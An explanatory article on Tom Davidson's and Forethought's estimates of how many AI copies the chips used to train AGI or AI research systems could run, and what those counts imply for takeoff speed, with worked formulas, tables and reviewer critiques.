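# Tom Davidson's estimates of how many AI workers could run after training, and what they imply for takeoff speed

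## Training compute, runtime compute and the number of copies

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training a system has enough chips to run many copies at once. If the system can do the work of a human professional, those copies form a new workforce, and a large enough workforce could speed up research, including research on AI itself. In 2023, while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson examined how large this workforce would be. He has since returned to the question with co-authors at Forethought, a research organisation.

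Davidson (2023) makes the estimate as part of *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study of how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. By AGI he means AI, either one system or several together, that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. An AI that can do a job replaces the people who do it only if there are enough copies to do all their work. The first part of his full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives the example of an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks in a world with only enough computing power to run one such system. Almost every human worker would still be needed. The report takes 10 billion AGIs as the point at which the collective cognitive abilities of AIs significantly exceed those of humans. Far fewer AIs would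 be needed to exceed human abilities in AI research, since only tens of thousands of people work on the software of leading AI systems.

### From training compute to copies

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations it does per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train an AI system. Runtime compute is the FLOP/s available for running trained systems. Training a system can take far more FLOP than using it once. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that took about 1e19 FLOP (a 1 followed by 19 zeros) to train and uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image, a billion times less.

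Algorithms also improve, so the same chips achieve more each year. Davidson accounts for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020 algorithms. If software in 2025 is ten times as efficient as in 2020, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. The two requirements used to count copies also assume 2020 algorithms. The training requirement is the FLOP needed to train AGI, and the runtime requirement is the FLOP/s needed to run one AGI that does the work of one human.

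Suppose that training uses *C* FLOP in total and lasts *T* seconds. The chips must then have been working at *C*/*T* FLOP/s. When training ends they are free for other work, and they are as fast as before. If one copy of the finished system needs *R* FLOP/s, the number of copies they can run at the same time is

copies = *C* / (*T* × *R*)

If a training run lasts ten million seconds (about four months), a training requirement of 1e36 FLOP implies chips that together do 1e29 FLOP/s. If each copy needs 1e16 FLOP/s to run, those chips could run 1e13 copies, or 10 trillion. The table repeats the calculation for two lower training requirements.

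| Training requirement | Combined speed of the training chips | Copies at 1e16 FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|
| 1e36 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP/s | 10 trillion |
| 1e31 FLOP | 1e24 FLOP/s | 100 million |
| 1e28 FLOP | 1e21 FLOP/s | 100,000 |

These rows illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. The top row agrees with Davidson, who reports that his best guesses of 1e36 FLOP and 1e16 FLOP/s, "with some other assumptions", imply about 10 trillion AGIs by the time someone trains the first. The assumption throughout is that the developer runs copies on all of the training chips and no others. The runtime requirement is also assumed to be 1e16 FLOP/s in every row, which matters a good deal. The table leaves out the option of compensating for a smaller training run by letting the AI compute for longer on each task, a tradeoff that Davidson's simulation can include.

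The length of the training run has a smaller effect. For a given training requirement, a longer run means fewer copies, because the developer needs fewer chips. Extending the run in the top row to a year would cut the number of copies to about 3 trillion.

Better algorithms leave the number of copies unchanged if they reduce the compute needed for training and running by the same factor, as they do in Davidson's framework. With software a thousand times as efficient as in 2020, training AGI would take 1e33 physical FLOP, the chips would need to perform only 1e26 FLOP/s, and each copy would use 1e13 FLOP/s, so the chips could again run 10 trillion copies. If the thousandfold gain applied only to training, the developer would need a thousandth of the chips, but each copy would need as much compute to run as before, and the number of copies would drop to 10 billion.

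Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had published a similar calculation a year earlier in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed that training would take 1e30 FLOP and that running each copy would take 1e14 FLOP/s, and found that the compute used in training could run several hundred million copies for a year.

### The training requirement

Davidson bases his figure of 1e36 FLOP on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. Cotra used facts about biology, above all how much computation the human brain does, to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median estimate was 1e35 FLOP. Davidson assumes that training AGI, which has to be able to do practically every cognitive task, takes ten times as much.

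Facts about the brain can inform estimates of training compute because training a system involves running it an enormous number of times. Estimating the compute needed to run the system is therefore a first step towards estimating the compute needed to train it. The next step is to estimate how much the system has to do for each piece of training data, which Bio Anchors calls the horizon length. The system may "think" for a few seconds before it learns whether it did well if the horizon is short, or for months if it is long. A one-month horizon is about five orders of magnitude longer than a ten-second one, so two people could agree entirely about the brain and still differ by a factor of 100,000 on training compute.

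Training with a longer horizon takes more compute, but running the finished system does not. If AGI turns out to need long-horizon training, the developer will therefore have enough chips to run far more copies. The 10 trillion figure is so large partly because the training requirement of 1e36 FLOP is so large.

Davidson calls the training requirement "highly uncertain" and grants that his median of 1e36 FLOP is high compared with some other people's. He reruns his analysis with a median of about 1e31, and elsewhere compares results at 1e33, 1e36 and 1e39. These values span eight orders of magnitude, and in the formula each one changes the number of copies tenfold. There was little evidence to narrow the range, since the largest training run he could point to in 2023 had used about 3e24 FLOP, more than eleven orders of magnitude below his median. The approach also assumes that some amount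 of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, given two to five years for experts to experiment with it, so someone who thinks AGI needs a new kind of algorithm will not accept any of these figures.

The conclusion is most likely to fail at the low end of the range. Davidson notes that if AGI takes less than 1e28 FLOP to train, there may not be enough copies to speed up research significantly. The 100,000 copies in the bottom row of the table would outnumber the people working on leading AI software, but perhaps only by a few times.

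### The runtime requirement

Estimates of the compute needed to run a human-level AI usually start from the brain, and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute is the most thorough. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He relies most on the one that estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. A brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, for a total of 1e13 to 1e15 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

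Carlsmith uses his other methods mainly as checks. One takes the compute needed to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. He reads the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that the range above is not much too low. Another method combines the brain's energy budget with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information, to get an upper limit. The last, which he did not vet, is based on how much information moves around the brain. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed.

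Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on these numbers. His training is in philosophy, neuroscientists disagree on the question, and he suspects that the experts willing to talk to him leaned towards low estimates of the compute required. If so, each copy would need more compute than he estimates, and fewer copies could run. He also leaves out memory and the speed at which data moves between chips, either of which could keep a real computer well below its theoretical FLOP/s.

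Davidson's 1e16 FLOP/s is ten times Carlsmith's central figure, which is the computation that would suffice given the right software, however hard that software might be to create. Davidson's figure is what an AGI would need with 2020 algorithms, so one would expect it to be larger, though how much larger is a matter of judgement. The simulation in which Davidson uses these values has a higher default, about 1.67e16 FLOP/s, which would reduce every count in the table by 40%.

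If training takes 1e36 FLOP, the highest requirement, the workforce would be large despite this uncertainty. There would be a trillion copies if each needed 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, and 100 million even at 1e21 FLOP/s, which he considers unlikely. If training takes 1e28 FLOP, whether the workforce is large depends on the runtime figure, because at 1e17 FLOP/s per copy there would be only 10,000 copies.

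Davidson notes in a footnote to *Takeoff speeds report* that an A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, rented for about $1 an hour and did about 1e14 FLOP/s. Ten of them match Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, so a brain's worth of compute cost about $10 an hour. Davidson concludes that once AI can perform a task, it will probably do so more cheaply than a person, since compute keeps getting cheaper. He adds that heavy demand for chips could push prices back up, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. At Davidson's own runtime requirement of 1e16 FLOP/s, the same calculation gives $100 an hour, which is more than most people earn. His argument then depends on chips and algorithms having improved by the time AGI arrives.

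### If the brain is a poor guide

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a referee for the report says they "don't really trust" Cotra-style estimates that compare the brain's computation with that of artificial neural networks. They would not be surprised if a network could do what the brain does with 1% as many synapses as the human cortex. They suggest possible reasons: artificial networks may have less noise, they carry out sequential steps much faster, and they learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly.

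A smaller network would mean fewer copies, even though each copy takes less compute to run, because training compute falls by more than runtime compute. Davidson mentions, as a rule of thumb, that a model ten times bigger might need a hundred times the training compute, because it has more connections to adjust and also learns from more data. By the same rule, if the network were a hundred times smaller than he expects, running a copy would take 1e14 FLOP/s instead of 1e16, and training would take 1e32 FLOP instead of 1e36. Over the same ten million seconds, the formula gives 100 billion copies, a hundredth of the original count. If the referee is right, AGI would be easier to reach and the AI workforce that comes with it would be smaller, though it would still be much larger than the human one.

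The same reasoning changes how to read the bottom row of the table, where AGI takes only 1e28 FLOP to train. If the whole difference from 1e36 comes from a smaller network, then by Davidson's rule of thumb the network would be 10,000 times smaller. Each copy would need 1e12 FLOP/s, and there would be a billion copies instead of the table's 100,000. If the difference comes from shorter horizons, each copy needs as much compute to run as before, and 100,000 is right. A low training requirement therefore implies a smaller workforce mainly when it doesn't reduce the compute needed to run each copy. Evidence about the brain doesn't settle which case applies, and the estimates from 2025 instead use the compute needed to run actual language models.

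## How the 2023 model counts AI workers and how much the count matters

The formula in the previous section gives the number of copies only at the moment a developer finishes training AGI. Takeoff speed depends on the years before that, when AI can do some tasks but not others. Davidson simulates those years with the Full Takeoff Model, an economic model in which AI gradually takes over tasks from people. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs and see the results.

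### One step of the simulation

Each time step of the simulation starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of software efficiency, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars spent. This number determines which tasks AI can perform. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, a run of 1e32 effective FLOP produces AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and a run of 1e36 produces AGI. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between these two runs, which is 10,000 here. Within the gap, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds more tasks than the one before.

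The simulation counts a task as automated only when AI can perform it and there is enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it now. *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example that if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones before it can take over the job. In a post about a draft of the report, Davidson therefore distinguishes AGI from "100%-AI", the point at which there is also enough compute to automate every cognitive task, and he measures takeoff as ending at 100%-AI.

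Whether AI can automate a task in software research depends on how many people do the task, how much compute an AI needs for it, and how much compute is available. Davidson assumes that the world "wakes up" to AI's potential once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's compute that runs AIs on software research then rises quickly, to a cap of about 20% in his summary and about 10% in the full text. He also assumes that an AGI doing research does about 60 times as much work as a person, because it thinks faster (10x), doesn't stop for sleep or leisure (3x) and is better motivated (2x).

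AI labour then adds to human labour in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. Software and chips improve, output grows, and some of the extra output pays for larger training runs. The next step starts from these new values. Better software adds effective compute to the next training run, which lets AI perform more tasks, and it also lets the same chips run more copies. With best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 5 years, compared with about 12 if AI contributes nothing to research or output.

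Software research also takes compute for experiments, and extra AI workers cannot substitute for it. Davidson writes in his summary that the model includes this, so a limited supply of chips can hold back progress no matter how many AIs there are. He says the same in one passage of the full text, but writes in a footnote that the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from experiments. The footnote may describe an earlier version, because the referee in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, who read a draft, agreed that adding experiments could be important.

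### What extra copies add

Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks in software research. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, total research effort is

research effort = *L*^(1 − *f*) × *C*^*f*

where *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is the effective compute that runs AIs on research, which is proportional to the number of copies. When AI does a quarter of the tasks, doubling the copies raises research effort by 19%. When AI does half of them, the same doubling raises it by 41%. Doubling the copies doubles the effort only when AI does everything.

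Large numbers of copies matter even less in the simulation, because the tasks that AI can't do limit how much the other tasks can add to output. The table shows how much automation multiplies output in a simplified case with no machines or buildings. In the middle column, there are just enough AIs to keep pace with people, who have moved to the remaining tasks. In the right-hand column, the number of AIs is unlimited.

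| Share of tasks automated | AIs keep pace with people | Unlimited AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

With half of all tasks automated, going from barely enough copies of the AI to an infinite number multiplies output by four. Training an AI that can do three-quarters of the tasks instead of half raises the upper limit on output by a factor of eight. During takeoff, a more capable AI can therefore increase output more than any number of extra copies of the current one. Davidson admits that the evidence for how strongly the unautomated tasks limit output is only weakly relevant. He also makes what he calls a "wild guess" that, after full automation, unlimited AGIs without more physical equipment would increase GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

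### Ten trillion AGIs or one billion

To count AGIs, the simulation divides all the FLOP/s in the world by the FLOP/s that the most demanding task requires. This understates how many people AI could replace, because many tasks take much less compute. In the full text's central estimate, AI that performs 20% of tasks needs 1e15 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what AGI needs. The count also covers more chips than the formula in the previous section, which used only the training chips. Davidson expects the largest training run to use about a tenth of the world's compute a few years after the world wakes up to AI's potential, so a worldwide count would be about ten times higher.

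Davidson's headline figure is 10 trillion AGIs, but in a footnote in the full text he describes the world when someone first trains AGI as "not too far off being able to run 1 billion AGIs". Another passage mentions tens of billions.

Davidson doesn't reconcile these figures, but they probably assume different training requirements. In one example elsewhere in the full text, AGI takes 1e32 FLOP to train, over four months, and 1e16 FLOP/s to run, so the training chips could then run about 1 billion copies. His best-guess training requirement is 10,000 times larger, which would raise the count to about 10 trillion with the other numbers unchanged.

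The discrepancy hardly matters for software research. If a tenth of 1 billion AGIs worked on it, they would outnumber the people working on leading AI software by thousands to one. The discrepancy matters more for the whole economy, since 1 billion is well below Davidson's threshold of 10 billion for AIs to surpass humans collectively. According to the same footnote, the world would typically reach 10 billion less than two years after the first AGI, because hardware and software would be improving quickly.

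### Making up for a smaller training run

Spare runtime compute can also let an AI think for longer, which often improves its results. For instance, the AI can generate many answers and submit the best one. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer could therefore train a smaller system than AGI requires and make up the difference with extra runtime compute, a substitution known as the training-runtime tradeoff.

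In Davidson's example, a developer does a training run of 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI needs, and has enough compute to run 100 billion AGIs. The formula in the previous section gives the same number for a run of ten million seconds. The developer uses this compute to run the weaker system instead, which perhaps produces the output of 1 billion AGIs. In this example, a training run 100 times too small reduces the output from the same runtime compute by a factor of 100. Davidson also gives a less favourable example, in which a run only ten times too small requires 100 times as much thinking. The table extends both examples to other training runs, assuming ten million seconds of training and 1e16 FLOP/s per AGI.

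| Training run | Full AGIs the chips could run | Equivalent output if a 10× smaller run needs 10× the thinking | Equivalent output if it needs 100× the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 FLOP | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 1e35 FLOP | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 1e34 FLOP | 100 billion | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 1e33 FLOP | 10 billion | 10 million | 10,000 |

Output falls quickly because a smaller run leaves the developer with fewer chips and makes each AI less efficient. In the least favourable case, a run a thousand times too small yields the equivalent of 10,000 AGIs, no more than the number of people already working on AI software. A developer can use a run that small only if it starts with an enormous surplus, so before AGI, the size of the headcount matters most here.

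Davidson thinks the tradeoff could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, "possibly more". Including it in the simulation moves his best-guess date about 5 years earlier, almost as large an effect as the roughly 6 years he attributes to earlier AI systems speeding up research and economic growth. In the post about the draft, Davidson adds that the tradeoff saves more time the more compute AGI takes to train.

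The draft that the referee read had the tradeoff switched off. The referee rated this a high-severity problem, arguing that the model's results were very sensitive to the tradeoff and that developers would almost certainly use it. They also disagreed with Davidson about its limits. Davidson had written that experiments supported a tradeoff of at least a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to allow it to continue almost indefinitely. The referee's own theoretical analysis gave a maximum of about three orders of magnitude, which matches the top of the range in Davidson's published summary. In that summary, Davidson also gives the tradeoff as one reason why the median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors.

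AI companies have since used the tradeoff in their ordinary products. The reasoning models they began to release in 2024 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The referee was right that developers would use the tradeoff, but that doesn't establish whether the tradeoff stops at three orders of magnitude.

### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges that Davidson had chosen. Some inputs were correlated, so that a high training requirement, for example, tended to go with a large effective FLOP gap. To find out which inputs matter most, the researchers also moved each one from a value that slows takeoff to a value that speeds it up, while keeping the others fixed. Epoch AI calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Davidson concludes from it that the most important inputs for takeoff speed are, in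 order:

1. the training requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the parallelisation penalty, which determines how much faster research goes when research effort doubles
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier it is for AI to automate software and hardware research than the rest of the economy
6. how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. the limit on the training-runtime tradeoff

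The list ranks effects on the length of takeoff. The tradeoff can bring AGI 5 years nearer, but it could still shorten takeoff only a little, and so rank seventh, if it also brought forward the point at which AI can automate 20% of tasks.

The runtime requirement, which directly determines how many copies the chips can run, is not on the list. Davidson finds that runtime compute is "rarely a bottleneck" to automation, because by the time a training run is large enough for AI to perform a task, there are nearly always enough chips to run the copies. For the same reason, he doesn't think it matters much that the simulation starts with 1.6 million people in software research, which he says is 10 to 100 times too many.

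The exception is when AGI takes little compute to train, because the developer would then have few chips to run it on. For hardware research, *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that a shortage of runtime compute would prevent automation only if AGI took less than about 1e31 FLOP to train, a figure Davidson marked as still to be confirmed. Software research employs fewer people, so he expects a shortage there only if AGI takes extremely little compute to train.

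### Why fewer copies can go with a faster takeoff

In Davidson's simulations, a lower training requirement makes takeoff faster, even though it means fewer copies can run, so the number of copies is not what mainly determines takeoff speed. He compares a set of simulations with a median training requirement of about 1e36 FLOP to a set with a median of about 1e31. In the previous section's table, these medians correspond to 10 trillion copies and 100 million.

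| | Median requirement 1e36 | Median requirement 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2033 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

One reason is that the effective FLOP gap is smaller. Davidson doubts that 1e27 effective FLOP would be enough to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, so the gap can be at most four orders of magnitude if AGI takes 1e31 FLOP, but could be as much as nine if it takes 1e36. His best guess is about four orders of magnitude overall, but two to three if AGI takes 1e30 FLOP and five to six if it takes 1e38 or more.

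Training runs can also grow faster when AGI is easier to train. The quickest way to enlarge a run is to use a larger share of existing chips, and Davidson guesses that this share could triple each year until it reaches a limit. If AGI is easy to train, takeoff begins while the share is still small, so developers can cross much of the gap just by increasing the share. He estimates that, without help from AI, developers would take two to three years to cross a gap of two orders of magnitude and about eight years to cross a gap of four.

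The low training requirement therefore causes both the faster takeoff and the smaller number of copies. If each AGI instead took more compute to run, there would also be fewer copies, but the gap would be just as wide and takeoff would be no faster.

The size of the gap is very uncertain. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had a training run about 300 times larger than its predecessor's, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a gap of only about two orders of magnitude. The referee objects that much of this evidence shows how quickly AI improves within one area, whereas the gap depends on how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. The referee thinks Davidson should treat the estimates as lower bounds and use the largest instead of averaging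 them. The gap could then be more than eight orders of magnitude, and takeoff would be slower than his model predicts.

The referee also criticises the ranking method, which changes one input while keeping the others at their default values. This can mislead because an input's effect may depend on those defaults. The referee suggests averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, testing inputs in pairs, and calculating how strongly each input correlates with the results across all the random simulations.

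This objection applies to the number of copies. As the previous section showed, the runtime requirement makes little difference if AGI takes 1e36 FLOP to train, but at 1e28 it could determine whether AI speeds up research much at all. A test that starts from the default of 1e36 can't detect this. The 10,000 random simulations vary all the inputs together, but Davidson uses them in his summary to show the range of outcomes, not to rank the inputs. The runtime requirement's absence from the list is therefore good evidence that the number of copies matters little, but only if AGI takes a very large amount of compute to train.

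## The 2025 estimates of how many AI researchers could run

In 2025 Davidson turned from AGIs working across the whole economy to AI researchers working inside AI companies. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the research and the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion. If better software is enough by itself, then sceptics are wrong to argue, as they often do, that chips take too long to design and manufacture for progress to become extremely fast. Eth and Davidson don't expect hardware to stay fixed, and they think any growth in it would make an explosion more likely.

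The 2025 estimates are for ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), which can do every task in AI research and development and so could replace any researcher or engineer who works remotely for a leading AI company. This is a lower bar than the AGI of the 2023 report, and far fewer copies would be enough to matter.

In the 2023 simulation, the number of copies grows partly because the world buys more and better chips. In the 2025 analysis, the chips that trained ASARA determine the initial number, and only better software can raise it.

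### Hundreds of thousands of copies

Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough chips to train a leading model in early 2025 could then run "probably hundreds of thousands" of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. They expect the number to reach many millions within a few years if companies use efficiency gains to run more copies instead of faster ones.

A standard approximation for language models shows where such numbers come from. These models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three-quarters of a word. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token of training data for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. If a model has *N* parameters and trains on *D* tokens for *T* seconds, its chips must do 6*ND*/*T* FLOP/s. A copy that writes *s*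 tokens a second needs 2*Ns* FLOP/s. Dividing the first by the second, as in the general formula for copies, gives

copies = 3*D* / (*T* × *s*)

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens over ten million seconds, and each copy writes 13 tokens, or about ten words, a second. The chips used for training could then run about 350,000 copies at once.

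Davidson had earlier made a similar calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs it. He assumed that GPT-4 had taken 3e25 FLOP and 115 days to train, and concluded that the same chips could run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. He also assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, which gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. In the formula, the tenfold increase in copies comes entirely from the increase in training data.

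How quickly the number of copies grows depends on how developers divide extra compute between larger models and more data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, a hundred times the training compute means ten times the data and ten times the copies. The table applies the rule to larger training runs, keeping the training time and writing speed from the illustration above.

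| Training run | Training data | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3e25 FLOP | 10 trillion tokens | 230,000 |
| 5e26 FLOP | 41 trillion tokens | 940,000 |
| 1e28 FLOP | 180 trillion tokens | 4 million |
| 1.9e29 FLOP | 800 trillion tokens | 18 million |

The top row uses Davidson's figure for GPT-4. The second uses the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known. Epoch AI finds that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 1e28 FLOP would come about two years after Grok 4. The bottom row is the limit that *Counting AGIs* gives for 2030, when it expects electricity supply to hold back further growth. Eth and Davidson's "many millions" is therefore plausible by about the end of the decade, even without better software.

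### What has changed by 2026

The formula assumes that almost all training consists of predicting text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. This adds training compute without making the model larger. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as learning from text, and the developer bought enough chips to finish in the same ten million seconds, the number of copies in the illustration would double from 350,000 to 700,000. If the developer instead kept the same chips and trained for twice as long, the number would not change.

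Reasoning models use many of their tokens for intermediate steps, so ten words a second from a reasoning model may contain much less finished work than ten words a second from GPT-4. Counting copies by their writing speed therefore becomes less informative.

Chips are also less efficient at running models than at training them. During training they process many tokens at once, but a running model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and its record of the task so far from memory. They can spend much of their time waiting for data, so the true number of copies is lower than the formula gives. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts shortages especially in long-context work, which is typical of AI agents.

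Estimates based on memory avoid this problem. In *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the memory shipped by then could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models. A company with a tenth of that memory could run about 3 to 17 million frontier agents, which again supports "many millions".

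### Compared with human researchers

Eth and Davidson guess that hundreds of thousands of people do research on AI software. They start from the 14 major AI conferences of 2023, which had 63,000 attendees in total and 16,000 at the largest, and assume that most researchers attended none of them. But the great majority of these researchers don't work on the most advanced systems. *Counting AGIs* estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of researchers have driven recent progress.

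Even 350,000 copies as good as top researchers would outnumber 10,000 researchers at the frontier by 35 to one. Eth and Davidson expect that by the time ASARA exists, the copies will do as much thinking as millions of top researchers, and that a large share of the copies could work on AI software.

Later work considers the speed of the copies as well as their number. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) notes that "full automation" could mean replacing each person with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones. It therefore stipulates that ASARA can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labour. In its example, 30,000 such AIs replace 1,000 people. These figures are part of a definition chosen to make the model precise, so they aren't separate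 evidence of how many copies the chips could run.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, gives a much higher estimate. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed, using only 6% of its compute. That is equivalent to 50 million AIs at human speed, but the estimate assumes that algorithms first become much more efficient and that the AIs run mostly on chips specialised for running models.

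### When each copy needs longer to think

The comparison with human researchers assumes that a copy writing ten words a second does as much useful work as an expert. Eth and Davidson warn that this may be false at first, because the first ASARA might need to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. If it needed 3,000 seconds, 10 million copies would do the work of about 3,300 experts, which is no more than the number of people already working at the frontier.

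This could easily happen, because the training-runtime tradeoff lets developers automate research sooner by using a weaker model, and the first ASARA may be such a model.

Eth and Davidson give two reasons why the problem may be less severe than it sounds. An AI that barely matches experts on the tasks that are hardest to automate will probably be much better than them at many others. Human researchers can also concentrate on the tasks where AI is least efficient. If AI could do 95% of the work, people could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%.

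Software also becomes more efficient over time, and about ten doublings of efficiency would close a thousandfold shortfall. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, in which case the shortfall would last about five years. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of research work fell equally fast, the shortfall would last about 2.7 years.

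For their slower estimate, Eth and Davidson chose a value between two other estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That figure excludes improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools. Another analysis found that the number of tokens a dollar buys at a fixed standard doubled every 3.6 months. Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, though Eth and Davidson think that better software accounts for most of the fall in prices.

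With hardware fixed, only the part of a price fall that comes from software increases the amount of work done, so 2.7 years is probably too short. The rate also varies greatly from task to task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on a harder set. At those rates, closing a thousandfold gap would take about two years or about six. The rate for AI research may differ from both. These calculations also leave out any help from the AI researchers themselves, which would shorten the time.

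### How fast the AI workforce would grow

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, use similar trends to estimate how quickly the AI workforce would grow once it matched the human one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. They multiply two trends:

- The cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year. They compare a version of GPT-3.5 that cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 with a better model that cost about $0.04 less than three years later.
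- The compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year.

Together these would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after the main training run add another factor of three, which would raise this to 75-fold. Human research effort grows by 4% a year at most. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even 25-fold is an underestimate, because developers could also use the gains to make each AI more capable, and a few exceptional researchers can achieve more than many average ones.

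The tenfold fall in running costs is the weaker of the two inputs. It nearly matches a doubling every 3.6 months, which Eth and Davidson considered too fast to use for software alone. With their six-month doubling, running costs would fall fourfold each year and the workforce would grow tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse support their figure by arguing that doubling effective training compute roughly halves running costs. But in a footnote to that argument, they calculate from the Chinchilla results that halving running costs takes four times as much effective training compute. On that calculation, running costs fall only about threefold a year, and the workforce grows eightfold.

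The 2.5-fold figure for compute may be too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so growth in FLOP/s alone can understate growth in the number of agents the chips could run.

Eightfold growth would still be far faster than 4%, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, though it does require the trends to last. They expect physical limits to slow the growth of training runs within a decade. Without AI speeding up its own development, they estimate that research effort would grow by an average of just over tenfold a year over that decade.

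### From trillions to millions

Davidson's 2023 best guesses imply 10 trillion AGIs, while the 2025 work describes millions of AI researchers. Forethought's August paper contains the numbers for a direct comparison. Its "very toy calculation" assumes that training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP and that ASARA then gets as much done per unit of compute as a human expert. The paper puts a human's lifetime learning at 1e24 FLOP. Spread over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, that means each copy would need about 1e15 FLOP/s.

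| | 2023 best guess | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1e36 FLOP | 1e28 FLOP |
| Running one copy | 1e16 FLOP/s | 1e15 FLOP/s |
| Unit | 2020-algorithm FLOP | physical FLOP |
| Copies after ten million seconds of training | 10 trillion | 1 million |

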